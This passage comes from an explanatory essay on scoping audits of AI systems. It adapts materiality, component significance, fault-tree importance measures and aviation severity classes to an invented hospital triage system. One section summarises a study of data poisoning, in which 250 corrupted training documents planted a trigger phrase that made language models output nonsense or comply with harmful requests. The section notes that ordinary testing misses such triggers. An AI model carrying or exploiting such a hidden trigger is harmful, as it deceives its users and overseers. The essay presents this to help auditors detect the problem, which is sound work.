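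A set of thresholds keeps much of what makes materiality useful, even though the argument for a single figure fails. In particular, the auditor records the thresholds before testing, which makes it harder to change what counts as a serious failure once the results are known.

### Letting affected people help decide

The thresholds in the table depend on value judgements that an auditor has no special authority to make. EU rules on sustainability reporting, which covers matters such as pollution and working conditions, use a different test called double materiality. A topic is material if it could affect the company's finances or if the company has a significant effect on people or the environment. A company whose factory poisons a river therefore has to report it even if the fine would be negligible. Companies are expected to consult affected people, or others who can speak for them, when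 deciding which topics are material.

A company that assesses its own effects may omit the embarrassing ones, so auditors check the assessment as well as the figures. ASSET (2025), a university teaching module, explains that the EU's sustainability reporting directive requires auditors to give an opinion on the double materiality process. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, examined ten engagements at six audit firms, covering the first such reports, for 2024. AFM's *CSRD assurance* (2026) reports that the firms set materiality by topic or by individual indicator, because a sustainability report contains many different units. Many teams lowered the threshold where they saw a higher risk, for instance if executives' pay depended on the indicator. But the firms used different ranges of percentages, so a company's choice of auditor could affect which errors count as material.

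Before seeing the client's list of material topics, one team wrote down the topics it expected to be material, so that the client's list would not bias its judgement. An AI auditor could easily do the same by listing the serious harms a system might cause before reading the developer's own risk assessment.

The IAASB's standard for sustainability assurance, ISSA 5000, becomes mandatory on 15 December 2026, according to acts.co.za's *IAASB Issues Materiality FAQs for ISSA 5000* (2026). IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) distinguishes between "determining" materiality for quantitative disclosures and "considering" it for qualitative ones. In the invented hospital, the auditor would determine a figure for long waits, but would consider whether the statement "a nurse reviews every score" could mislead the board. Omissions also count, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000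 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The guidance accompanying IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) covers double materiality only "when required".

ACCA's *Demystifying materiality in accordance with ISSA 5000*, a case study from a professional body for accountants, distinguishes a company's materiality assessment from that of its sustainability auditor. The company decides which topics belong in the report, and the auditor decides how large an error in each would matter. To help the auditor decide this, ACCA groups disclosures that are expressed in similar ways and attract similar interest and tolerance for error from readers. The auditor cannot just accept the company's list of topics, though. BDO's *New IAASB guidance clarifies the application of materiality under ISSA 5000* warns companies that an auditor may find important omissions even when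 managers think their assessment is complete.

### A trial on Amsterdam's crowd monitor

*Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapted the method from sustainability reporting to AI audits. Sewandono first interviewed three auditors at one large accountancy firm in the Netherlands, each of whom had worked on about three AI audits. The auditors collected questions for each client from various published frameworks, and had trouble deciding which were relevant and how to combine them. Two of the three did not see scoping itself as a problem, but all three saw merit in the proposed method.

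Sewandono then compared fourteen frameworks containing 595 questions. Frameworks from auditing bodies and regulators averaged 75 questions, academic frameworks 19, and those from AI developers 16. Sewandono merged the questions into one list of 245, arranged under the European Commission's seven themes for trustworthy AI. Technical robustness and safety has 80 questions, while societal and environmental well-being has 13.

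To choose among the seven themes, the auditor first studies the client, the system and the people with a stake in it. The auditor then chooses the perspective of society, the business or the environment, and finds people who represent it. These people rank the themes by importance, and the auditor keeps the highest-ranked ones and adapts the questions under each to the system. The auditor carries out every step because a client could otherwise limit the audit to the system's known strengths.

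Sewandono tried this on Public Eye, which counts people in camera images at four places in Amsterdam so that the city can respond to overcrowding. One afternoon at one of the sites, 20 people used cards to rank the themes. Privacy, transparency and fairness ranked highest. Sewandono kept these three, judging that two would be too shallow and four too broad. These themes contain 76 of the 245 questions, and the audit would have skipped all 80 on technical robustness and safety. People who often came to the area ranked that theme third, but occasional visitors, who outnumbered them three to one, ranked it fifth.

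Five of the 20 people contradicted their earlier answers, although excluding those five did not significantly change the ranking. Sewandono also concedes that fairness ranked high even though an auditor who understood Public Eye's design would consider bias unlikely. The city wanted to approve any findings before publication, so the trial ended with a list of questions that nobody asked the city.

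The trial therefore shows that an auditor can carry out the scoping steps, but not that they lead to a good scope. Nobody gathered evidence on the three chosen themes or the four omitted ones, so a serious fault could lie in either group. A better test would audit all seven themes in several systems and count how many material failures lay outside the top three. The method also helps an auditor choose themes rather than components, so an auditor who has chosen privacy still has to decide whether to test the cameras, the counting model or the place where the images go.

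The method would have another weakness in the invented hospital. A random sample of 20 patients would have about an 82% chance of including no emergency patients, and an emergency patient couldn't rank cards anyway. The auditor would do better to ask former emergency patients and their relatives about harms instead of technical themes. For example, the auditor could ask how much longer they would accept waiting for treatment of a minor injury if that meant the hospital missed fewer emergencies.

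Patients know better than an auditor how much a harm would matter to them, but they usually don't know how likely it is or which component might cause it. Their answers are a good reason to add a harm to the table or tighten a threshold, but a low ranking from people in the waiting room would be a poor reason to remove missed emergencies from the table.

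## Significance: which components carry enough of the risk

The invented hospital's thresholds define a serious failure, but the auditor still has to decide which of the seven components are most likely to cause one. Financial auditors face the same decision when a group contains more companies than they can examine closely. For years they looked for "significant" components, which carried much of the group's risk because of their size or nature. The IAASB dropped that category in 2022, but both criteria remain useful.

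### The old test for company groups

The UK edition of the old standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 600 (Revised November 2019)*, let auditors measure a component's size as a share of a benchmark such as the group's assets, profit or turnover. It gave 15% as an example threshold for significance, though auditors could choose a higher or lower percentage. A small component could also be significant if it was likely to contain special risks. The FRC's example was a company that trades foreign currency.

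Auditors had to fully audit every component that was significant because of its size. If a component was significant because of special risks, they could instead examine only the affected accounts or carry out procedures aimed at those risks. For all other components, they carried out only analytical procedures at group level, checking whether figures looked plausible, for instance by comparing them with last year's. If this left too little evidence, they examined some of the smaller components more closely and varied the selection over time.

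A hypothetical retail group has revenue of £500 million. Its shops bring in £350 million, its online business £100 million, its property company £40 million and its currency desk £10 million. The shops (70%) and the online business (20%) pass a 15% test on revenue, so both receive full audits. The currency desk has only 2% of revenue, but the auditor examines its contracts because currency trading is a special risk. The property company has 8% and receives only a plausibility check. But it would easily pass a 15% test on assets if it owned most of the group's land and buildings.

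### Why the IAASB abolished the category

IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2022) attributes the revision to inspection findings, consultation and a review of how the auditing standards were working. According to The Accountant, the board's chair, Tom Seidenstein, said regulators had identified group audits as an area requiring attention. Groups had also become more complex, and many relied on shared service centres, so a list of their legal entities could be a poor guide to where errors arise.

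Under the revised ISA 600, which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023, the auditor starts with the whole group's accounts, asks where a material error could arise, and works down to the components that could cause it. The risk from a lawsuit, for example, may exist only in the units that operate in one country. IFAC's *Introduction to International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) explains that the IAASB, which issued the standard, wanted auditors to think harder about what work to do, where to do it and who should do it.

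An auditor may still examine all of a component's figures, some of its accounts or one particular point, but the component's size no longer determines which. ICAEW's *Auditing groups* (2025), guidance from a professional body for accountants, summarises the change as "no more default scoping based on significance alone". ICAEW's *The changing nature of group audits* (2024) notes that group-level analysis is no longer necessarily enough for small components, so they may need more attention than before.

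The revision also deals with a gap in the size test. Suppose the invented retail group consisted of ten regional chains of equal size. Each would have 10% of every benchmark, so none would be significant by size, although together they would make up the entire group. Under the old standard, auditors were expected to examine some of the chains in this situation. The revised standard also lets them sample all the sales as a single population if the chains are alike, use the same controls and keep their sales records in one place.

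### How small risks add up

Auditors who examine the ten chains separately face aggregation risk, which the IAASB defines as the probability that undetected or uncorrected misstatements together exceed materiality for the group accounts. The group auditor therefore sets component performance materiality, the amount used in testing one component, below the group's performance materiality. The more the auditor splits the figures across components, the lower this amount should usually be, though it can be close to the group's for a component that makes up most of the group.

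Each component can have a different figure, and the figures may add up to more than the group's. Suppose the retail group has materiality of £1 million and performance materiality of £700,000. Dividing £700,000 equally among the ten chains gives each £70,000, which keeps the total within £700,000 even if every chain has an undetected error of that size and all the errors overstate profit. But if the errors are independent and equally likely to raise or lower profit, many cancel, and the typical size of the total grows only with the square root of the number of chains. Dividing by √10 instead of 10 gives each chain about £221,000.

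The IAASB does not prescribe such a formula and leaves the figure to professional judgement. The auditor also has to consider what kinds of error to expect. If all ten chains use the same faulty billing program, their errors will probably be in the same direction, and £70,000 is the safer limit.

An AI auditor can use the same reasoning for harms that add up. In the invented hospital, the working figure for ordinary patients who wait an extra hour was 3%. Suppose the language model, the risk model and the connecting software can each cause such waits. One patient's early treatment does not cancel another's delay, so the auditor has less reason than an accountant to set generous limits for each component. The auditor might allow each one about 1%.

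Missed emergencies need a different calculation, because a single one can cause a death. Suppose a system has ten components, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests missed. The chance that all ten are free of such faults is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one has such a fault is about 40%. To hold that total at 5%, each component's chance p must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p must be about 0.5%. A 0.5% target keeps the total at or below 5% even if the faults are not independent, because the chance of at least one fault cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is ten times 0.5%, or 5%.

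The same ten 5% chances may be tolerable when the errors are amounts of money. Suppose each of ten retail chains has a 5% chance of containing an undetected overstatement of £400,000. The total exceeds £1 million only if at least three chains have one, which has a probability of about 1.2%. An AI auditor who used this calculation for a harm that a single fault can cause would report a risk of about 1% when the true risk was 40%.

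Reaching the stricter target may require less extra testing than it seems. Suppose each of the ten components has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault before testing, and that such a fault shows up in one test case out of 100. After 230 cases per component, the chance that a given component has a fault that every test missed is about 5%. After 460 cases, it is about 0.5%. Doubling the number of tests therefore cuts the chance that at least one of the ten has a missed fault from about 40% to 5%. But if a fault shows up in only one case out of 10,000, the auditor would need a hundred times as many cases to reach either figure.

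These calculations also assume that the auditor tests all ten components. If the budget covers only three, each of the other seven still has a 50% chance of a serious fault, and the probability that at least one of them has one is over 99%. Perfect tests of the chosen three would not change that figure, so the auditor needs a good reason to believe that the omitted components are less likely to have faults or that their faults would do less harm.

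### Applying both tests to the hospital

A natural benchmark for an AI system is the share of cases that a component affects or decides. For the invented hospital, the old size test and special-risk test would give these results:

| Component | Share of patients | Passes a 15% test | Possible special risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 100% | Yes | Omits a danger sign from the summary |
| Risk model | 99% | Yes | Scores an unusual emergency too low |
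| Past patient records | None directly | No | Contain too few emergencies |
| Emergency rule | 1% | No | Fails to call a doctor |
| Connecting software | 100% | Yes | Loses an urgent message |
| Nurse's screen | 100% | Yes | Makes an urgent case look routine |
| Test set and test tools | None directly | No | Hide faults in the other components |

The size test would exclude the emergency rule because it decides only 1% of cases. Under the old standard's default for small components, the auditor might only check that the rule called about as many doctors this month as last month. That comparison would not reveal that the rule had always missed one kind of heart attack.

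Size is a better guide to risk in accounting than in AI, because in accounting it puts some limit on the possible error. A company that reports revenue of £10 million cannot have overstated it by more than £10 million, although it could have left out any amount. An AI component's share of use does not limit the harm it can do in each case.

The auditor could instead use a benchmark based on the share of patients a component covers. The emergency rule would score 100%, because it reads every patient's summary. It would also easily pass a benchmark based on the share of emergency patients, because it is designed to identify them. But to choose that benchmark, the auditor would already have to know that missed emergencies were the main danger, and could then select the rule without a percentage.

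The special-risk test catches the emergency rule, but it can also catch too many other components. Someone can describe an alarming failure for every component in the table, so the test does little to help an auditor who can test only three properly. Group auditors had less trouble with this because a special risk did not commit them to a full audit. They could look at the currency desk's contracts and ignore its office expenses. Similarly, the hospital's auditor could check how the screen displays urgent cases without testing the rest of the screen.

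The revised approach would start with the emergency patient left waiting. The auditor would ask how this could happen, which components could contribute, and whether one test could cover several of them. Running the original notes of 300 emergency patients through the whole emergency route would test the language model, the emergency rule and the connecting software together, much as a group auditor samples the sales of ten chains as one population. But the result would apply only to the kinds of emergency among the 300. The auditor would also still need to examine how the developers' own test tools had shaped the system.

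### When 250 documents are enough

The size test can be even more misleading for training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) examines how much corrupted text it takes to change a language model's behaviour.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to corrupt, because they train on more text. To test this, the team trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double the usual amount of text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents, and the team ran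 every combination three times with different random starting points.

With 250 corrupted documents, models of every size learned to produce nonsense when a particular phrase appeared in the input and to behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who needed to corrupt 0.1% of the data would have had to supply roughly 155,000 documents of the same average length.

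The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model. The corrupted examples made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and their number again mattered much more than their percentage of the training data.

The largest model that the team trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, so the number of documents needed might differ for much larger models. Making a model produce nonsense is also a simple change, and a subtler one might need more documents. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The documents were also corrupted deliberately, and 250 documents with ordinary mistakes would not necessarily do as much damage.

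Even so, they are a strong reason not to rank data sources by size. A website that supplied 0.01% of the largest model's training text would contain about sixty times as much text as the 250 documents. An auditor should ask who can add to or change each source, and whether anyone inspects the additions. A small collection that strangers can edit may deserve more attention than a huge archive that nobody has altered for years.

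This also affects the invented hospital's language model. The auditor could not see its training data and planned to test its outputs instead. Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can miss a fault that appears only with a trigger, since testers are unlikely to type the right phrase by chance. Output tests can show how the model handles ordinary notes, but they are weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it. The study gives no comparable number for the hospital's risk model, a different kind of model that learns from patient records.

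### Fixed thresholds or judgement

Despite these failures, a fixed threshold has some advantages. Two auditors who use the same percentage and benchmark will choose the same components, and readers can check the choice. A junior auditor can also tell a reluctant developer that the rule requires testing any model that handles 20% of the traffic, which is harder to dispute than a claim that the model seems risky.

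The accounting firm PwC (2020) made a similar case in its comments on the draft of the revised ISA 600. It said the old framework safeguarded the rigour of group audits and helped auditors agree on where to work. Full audits of large components also involved local auditors, who could notice risks that the group auditor had missed. PwC supported a risk-based approach but thought the draft gave too little guidance on choosing components. Its experienced partners found that working down from the group's accounts was harder in diverse conglomerates than in centrally managed groups. An AI developer with dozens of loosely related products might likewise be harder to audit this way than the invented hospital.

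But companies can manipulate thresholds too. The old standard defined a component as an entity or activity for which managers prepared financial information, so managers influenced which units auditors measured. If the retail group's online business reported as two businesses with revenue of £50 million each, neither would reach 15% of the group's revenue. The FRC allowed auditors to identify components at a higher level, so an alert auditor could have combined the two. An AI developer could divide a model with 16% of the traffic into two versions with 8% each. A threshold is hard to manipulate only if the auditor chooses the benchmark and decides how to count components before the developer knows which ones will fall below the threshold.

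Auditors' judgement of which components are significant can be biased towards those that are easiest to examine. The IAASB recognises this danger in group audits, and Brundage and colleagues recognise it in AI audits. If the hospital's supplier refuses access to the language model, the auditor has a motive to decide that the model is not very risky. The revised standard offers some protection by requiring auditors to document how they determined the components and set the working figure for each. It also suggests making the choice of components to test somewhat unpredictable, so that companies find it harder to hide fraud where auditors never look.

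It is hard to say which approach helps auditors choose components better, because most of the evidence is predictions about the draft standard. Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, welcomed the extra flexibility, and the FRC saw potential for "significant improvements" in how group auditors assess risk. After the standard took effect, Jez Williams, a training director, said in ICAEW's *Group auditing* (2026) that guidance seemed slow to reach front-line audit staff. Scoping was one of the main topics raised on his courses, especially how to calculate component performance materiality. The new approach is evidently difficult to apply, but that does not mean its results are worse.

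Inspections done before the revised standard took effect suggest that the old approach did not guarantee good work. In its 2023 programme, the French audit regulator H2A found deficiencies in component-level work in 57% of 145 group audits, according to Ciferi, a commercial guide to auditing. But the figure covers deficient work at components in general, so it may include components that auditors were right to choose but examined badly. Comparing the two approaches would require later inspections that count serious errors in the components auditors left out.

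An auditor can combine the two approaches. BDO worried that auditors would lose useful information if they stopped considering financial size, and proposed that they "stand back" to check that they had not overlooked it. An AI auditor could select components by risk and then list every omitted component that affects more than 15% of cases, with a reason for each omission. The auditor should use this threshold only to add components to the scope, not to remove those with a small share of use.

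Suppose the hospital's auditor selects the language model, the emergency rule and the test tools. The risk model, the connecting software and the screen are all above 15%, so the auditor has to explain why each was left out. For the connecting software, the reason might be that the 300 emergency cases already pass through it. For the risk model, there might be no reason except that the money ran out. The auditor might then decide to spend less on the test tools and give the risk model at least a short test.

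## Criticality: components whose failure alone is dangerous

A component's share of patients and its special risks help an auditor judge how much risk it carries now. A component that seldom fails may carry very little risk now, yet do more damage than any other when it fails. Faulty brakes cause few road accidents because brakes are reliable, but a car without brakes would be lethal. Safety engineers therefore measure a component's contribution to current risk separately from its criticality, which is how much damage its failure would do.

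### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Both measurements can start from a fault tree, a diagram of the ways one particular accident could happen. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) describe the method in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA. The analyst writes the accident, called the top event, at the top and works backwards through its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together. The analyst stops at basic events, which are failures that need no further explanation.

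For the invented hospital, the top event is that an emergency patient is left waiting. The connecting software carries both the emergency rule's call for a doctor and the risk model's score, so the patient waits if the software fails. If the software works, the patient waits only if the emergency rule misses the danger signs and the risk model scores the patient too low. An OR gate at the top of the tree joins the software's failure to an AND gate, which joins the other two failures. A full tree would include the language model and the nurse's screen, but three components are enough to show the arithmetic.

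A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event and contains nothing unnecessary. This tree has two:

- the software fails;
- the risk model and the emergency rule both fail.

If the software and the risk model both fail, the patient also waits, but that combination isn't minimal because the software's failure is enough.

A cut set with only one event is often a weak link, and Stamatelatos and colleagues note that engineers concentrate their upgrades there. They also warn that several likely and almost harmless failures occurring together are often more dangerous than one unlikely disaster. The hospital's tree contains an example of each.

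The analyst can then assign each component a probability of failing for a given emergency patient, such as 0.001 for the software and 0.1 each for the risk model and the emergency rule. If the last two fail independently, which is doubtful because both read the same summary, they fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Adding the probabilities of the two cut sets gives 0.011, a common approximation that slightly overcounts because both can occur at once. The exact figure is 1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.01) = 0.01099. With 500 emergencies a year, the hospital would miss about 5.5.

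### Two measures of importance

Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define several measures of how much each basic event matters. Two of them are common in nuclear safety. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of the present risk that involves the component:

F-V = P(at least one minimal cut set containing the component occurs) ÷ P(top event)

Risk achievement worth, or RAW, is the number of times the risk would rise if the component were certain to fail:

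RAW = P(top event, given that the component fails) ÷ P(top event)

The software's F-V is 0.001 ÷ 0.01099, or 0.09. If the software is certain to fail, every emergency patient waits, so its RAW is 1 ÷ 0.01099, or 91. The risk model's F-V is 0.01 ÷ 0.01099, or 0.91. If the risk model is certain to fail, a patient waits whenever the software or the emergency rule also fails. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.1009, so the risk model's RAW is 0.1009 ÷ 0.01099, or 9.2.

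| Component | Failure probability | F-V | RAW | Missed emergencies a year if it always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting software | 0.001 | 0.09 | 91 | 500 |
| Risk model | 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.2 | About 50 |
| Emergency rule | 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.2 | About 50 |

The F-V values add up to more than 1 because the risk model and the emergency rule share a cut set, which is counted in full in both values.

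The two measures rank the components in opposite orders. An auditor with time to test two of the three who looked only at F-V would leave out the software, even though its failure would do ten times as much damage as the failure of either of the others.

Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Vesely, Davis and colleagues defined risk achievement worth in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983) and recommended it for deciding where to maintain reliability. For deciding what to improve, they defined risk reduction worth, which is based on how far the risk would fall if a component were perfect. In this example, risk reduction worth gives the same ranking as F-V. The hospital's developers should start by improving the risk model or the emergency rule, because perfecting either would reduce missed emergencies from 5.5 a year to 0.5.

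An auditor, by contrast, has to find out whether the components are as reliable as their developers claim. If the risk model fails twice as often as claimed, missed emergencies rise to about 10 a year. If the software fails with probability 0.05 instead of 0.001, they rise to about 30. The software's small F-V depends entirely on that 0.001, which is reassuring only if someone has good evidence for it.

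But risk achievement worth (RAW) cannot set priorities alone either. Every component that could cause the accident by itself has the same RAW, the highest possible in the tree. A power failure at the hospital or an earthquake that flattens the building would score the same as a software failure. An auditor who finds ten such components still has to ask which could plausibly fail from a weakness no one has noticed.

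### Four classes of nuclear equipment

Owners of US nuclear plants can use both measures to decide which equipment needs the most care. The older regulations set a fixed list of accidents that a plant must withstand, and they classify the equipment needed to withstand them as "safety-related". This equipment receives special treatment, which the NRC's *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* describes as requirements that give more assurance than normal industrial practice. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), an industry document, later risk assessments suggested that some safety-related equipment had little effect on safety, while some equipment outside the category was important.

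A 2004 rule, 10 CFR 50.69, lets nuclear plant owners reclassify their equipment by whether it is safety-related under the older regulations and whether it performs a safety-significant function. eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, the current text of the rule, defines such a function as one whose loss or degradation could seriously affect risk, safety margins or defence in depth (the use of several layers of protection). Together, the two criteria produce four classes, RISC-1 to RISC-4.

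The invented hospital could sort its components in the same way if the first question were whether the developers label a component as a safety feature. Two small additions to the system, a filter that removes swear words from the notes and a program that prints monthly statistics, complete the table:

| | Labelled as a safety feature | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could be serious | Class 1: emergency rule | Class 2: connecting software |
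| Failure would matter little | Class 3: swear-word filter | Class 4: statistics program |

Class 2 is the most useful for an auditor, because it contains dangerous components that nobody thinks of as safety equipment. An auditor can save money on class 3. A plant owner may drop some of the special treatment for class 3 equipment, but must still inspect and test it and correct any faults. An AI developer may call a component a "safety filter" because it prevents embarrassment. An auditor who tests everything with that label could run out of money before reaching the connecting software.

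The Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline gives thresholds for the second question. A component is a candidate for the safety-significant classes if its F-V exceeds 0.005, its RAW exceeds 2, or the RAW for a shared failure of several components, including this one, exceeds 20. In the guideline's example, a valve with a RAW of only 1.7 qualifies because its F-V is about 0.011. An auditor can copy the rule that exceeding one threshold is enough, but not the numbers. The first two thresholds are meant for plants with far more equipment, and all three of the hospital's components would easily exceed both.

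The numbers were contentious even in the nuclear industry. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the nuclear regulator, called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". Different applications used different thresholds, and nobody knew how these related to the chance of an actual accident. Any gaps in the underlying risk assessment also carry over into the measures, and a group of components may be important even if no single member is.

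For these reasons, plant owners also check how the measures depend on doubtful assumptions. For example, they raise and lower all the estimates of human error to see whether any component crosses a threshold. A panel with experts in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design and systems engineering then reviews the results. Under the guideline, the panel can always move a component into a safety-significant class but can move one out only in limited cases. An audit team under pressure from a developer could adopt the same restriction.

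The rule also requires owners to sort whole systems instead of selected components. The Nuclear Energy Institute explains that a component may serve several functions, and someone who looks at it in isolation may miss one. If the hospital's connecting software also sends appointment reminders, an auditor who first examines it while checking reminders could easily conclude that its failures are harmless.

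The committee reported that some plant owners used no importance measures. They instead used top event prevention analysis to find success paths, which are sets of components that prevent the accident if they all work. In the hospital's tree, the software and the emergency rule form one success path, and the software and the risk model form another. An auditor with resources for two thorough tests could choose the software and the emergency rule. If both work, the patient gets a doctor even if the risk model is useless. This choice requires no probabilities, but it depends on the tree being correct, and it would fail if the language model wrote a bad summary.

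### Severity classes in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers start by listing the ways each function of an aircraft could fail and classifying each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Two industry documents link these classes to the work required, ARP4754B for the development of aircraft and their systems and DO-178C for their software. Software is level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if it would have no effect on safety. Developers must produce the most evidence that level A software works, and people who didn't write it must check more of it.

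This resembles ranking by risk achievement worth, because the level depends on the consequences of a software failure, not its expected frequency. ARP4754B also makes some allowance for cut sets, sometimes letting developers build one or both functions to a lower level if a catastrophe requires two independent failures. By this reasoning, the hospital's connecting software would need the strictest treatment, while the emergency rule and the risk model could each be treated slightly less strictly if they really were independent.

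A severity class is still a judgement and can be wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they pushed the nose up. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. A high reading from either of two sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

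In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The accidents killed 346 people. In both cases a single sensor gave a false high reading, which caused the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times in six minutes.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examines how Boeing classified this hazard. Boeing classified unintended operation of MCAS during normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise that the stabiliser was moving, correct it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow the standard runaway-stabiliser procedure if the movement continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation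 Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, allowed these assumptions. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator, and kept the same classification.

In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and observed how the pilots responded, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In the accidents, the sensor's false reading triggered MCAS and also shook the captain's control column and produced alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

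On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. But the NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for all possible alerts when they assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking such assumptions. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, and Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities led the crash investigations.

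Davis and colleagues treat the crashes as integration failures and point out that aerospace audits require system-level tests for system-level faults. By that standard, Boeing's test of the stabiliser's movement was too narrow, however carefully Boeing ran it, because it left out the alerts.

The invented hospital's developers could make a similar mistake by arguing that a failure of the connecting software is minor because the nurse would see a blank screen and check on the patient. If they assume that a busy nurse overlooks only one blank screen in ten, the software's cut set becomes "the software fails and the nurse overlooks it", with a probability of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. That assumption removes most of the reason to test the software, because it lowers the software's F-V from 0.09 to 0.01 and its RAW from 91 to about 11, barely above the risk model's.

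An auditor can check that assumption by disconnecting the software during a realistic exercise and watching what happens. The exercise should reproduce the whole failure, because if a network fault also freezes the patient list and sets off three other warnings, the nurse may deal with those first.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

An AI developer might object that this arithmetic does not apply to its system. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody knows the probability that a new language model will omit a danger sign. Software also fails differently from a valve. Fault tree analysts commonly assume that a part fails at random at a constant rate λ, so its chance of failing within time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Software does not wear out, and a line of code that mishandles names with an apostrophe will mishandle all of them until someone repairs it.

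The second half of the objection applies to that formula more than to fault trees in general. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow software errors as basic events, and analysts can enter a probability per use directly, as they usually do for human errors. In the hospital, the risk model's 0.1 can mean that one emergency patient in ten has features that the model scores too low, so the randomness comes from which patients arrive and not from the model.

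On that interpretation, the 0.1 applies only to the current version of the model and the current mix of patients, so a new clinic could change it. It is also an average across patients. If the model always underrates heart attacks in young women, the probability for them is 1, and the auditor will learn nothing new by running the same test cases again.

Systematic faults also make risk achievement worth a more realistic measure, because they can make a component certain to fail, as the measure assumes. For example, an update might change the format of the connecting software's messages so that nothing gets through until somebody notices, and an average over the whole year would obscure a day like that.

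When failure probabilities are unknown, the auditor can rank components by consequence alone. Some nuclear plants, for example, have no full risk assessment for fire, only a screening that rules out harmless scenarios. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline, these plants treat every component that helps control a remaining scenario as safety-significant. This selects more equipment than a full assessment would, and an owner who objects can carry out the full assessment to shorten the list. An AI auditor could similarly treat a component as critical until the developer supplies evidence that it isn't.

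In the hospital, ranking by consequence puts the software first because it can cause the accident alone. The risk model and the emergency rule tie for second because each can cause it only if something else also fails. But the 737 MAX shows that this ranking also depends on estimates, since someone has to judge whether a pilot or a nurse would prevent the harm.

The auditor can also use ranges. Three engineers might put the software's failure probability at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.05. With the other two components unchanged, the results are:

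| Software's failure probability | Missed emergencies a year | F-V: software | F-V: risk model | RAW: software | RAW: risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 0.001 | 5.5 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 91 | 9.2 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 17 | 2.4 |

The engineers' disagreement reverses the F-V ranking but leaves the RAW ranking unchanged. It also shows the auditor what to investigate, because the hospital misses either five emergencies a year or thirty depending on which engineer is right. Averaging the three estimates would give 0.017 and hide the disagreement.

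Haugen and Rausand recommend a similar procedure. The analyst starts with rough estimates and calculates Birnbaum's measure for each component, which is the probability of the accident if the component fails minus the probability if it works. The software scores 1 − 0.01, or 0.99, and the risk model scores 0.1009 − 0.001, or about 0.1. The analyst then spends most of the time finding better data for the components with high scores. A component's own failure probability does not affect its score. Haugen and Rausand say this may be a weakness, but it is convenient for an auditor who doesn't know that probability.

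Researchers have begun to adapt these methods for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a framework in which assessors search systematically for hazards, trace chains of cause and effect forwards and backwards, and record their uncertainty and reasoning in a workbook. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree covers only the faults its author considers realistic, and the systematic search addresses this limitation. Even if the numbers are poor, the written reasoning helps a second assessor find the estimate they disagree with.

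*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how probabilistic modelling uses fault trees and similar diagrams to assign each step towards an accident a probability instead of a yes or no. It also describes key risk indicators, which are measurements of a system's behaviour used as indirect evidence of risk. In the hospital, one indicator could be the number of messages that the connecting software has to send twice. These retries are far more common than lost messages, so an increase might warn the auditor before any patient is harmed.

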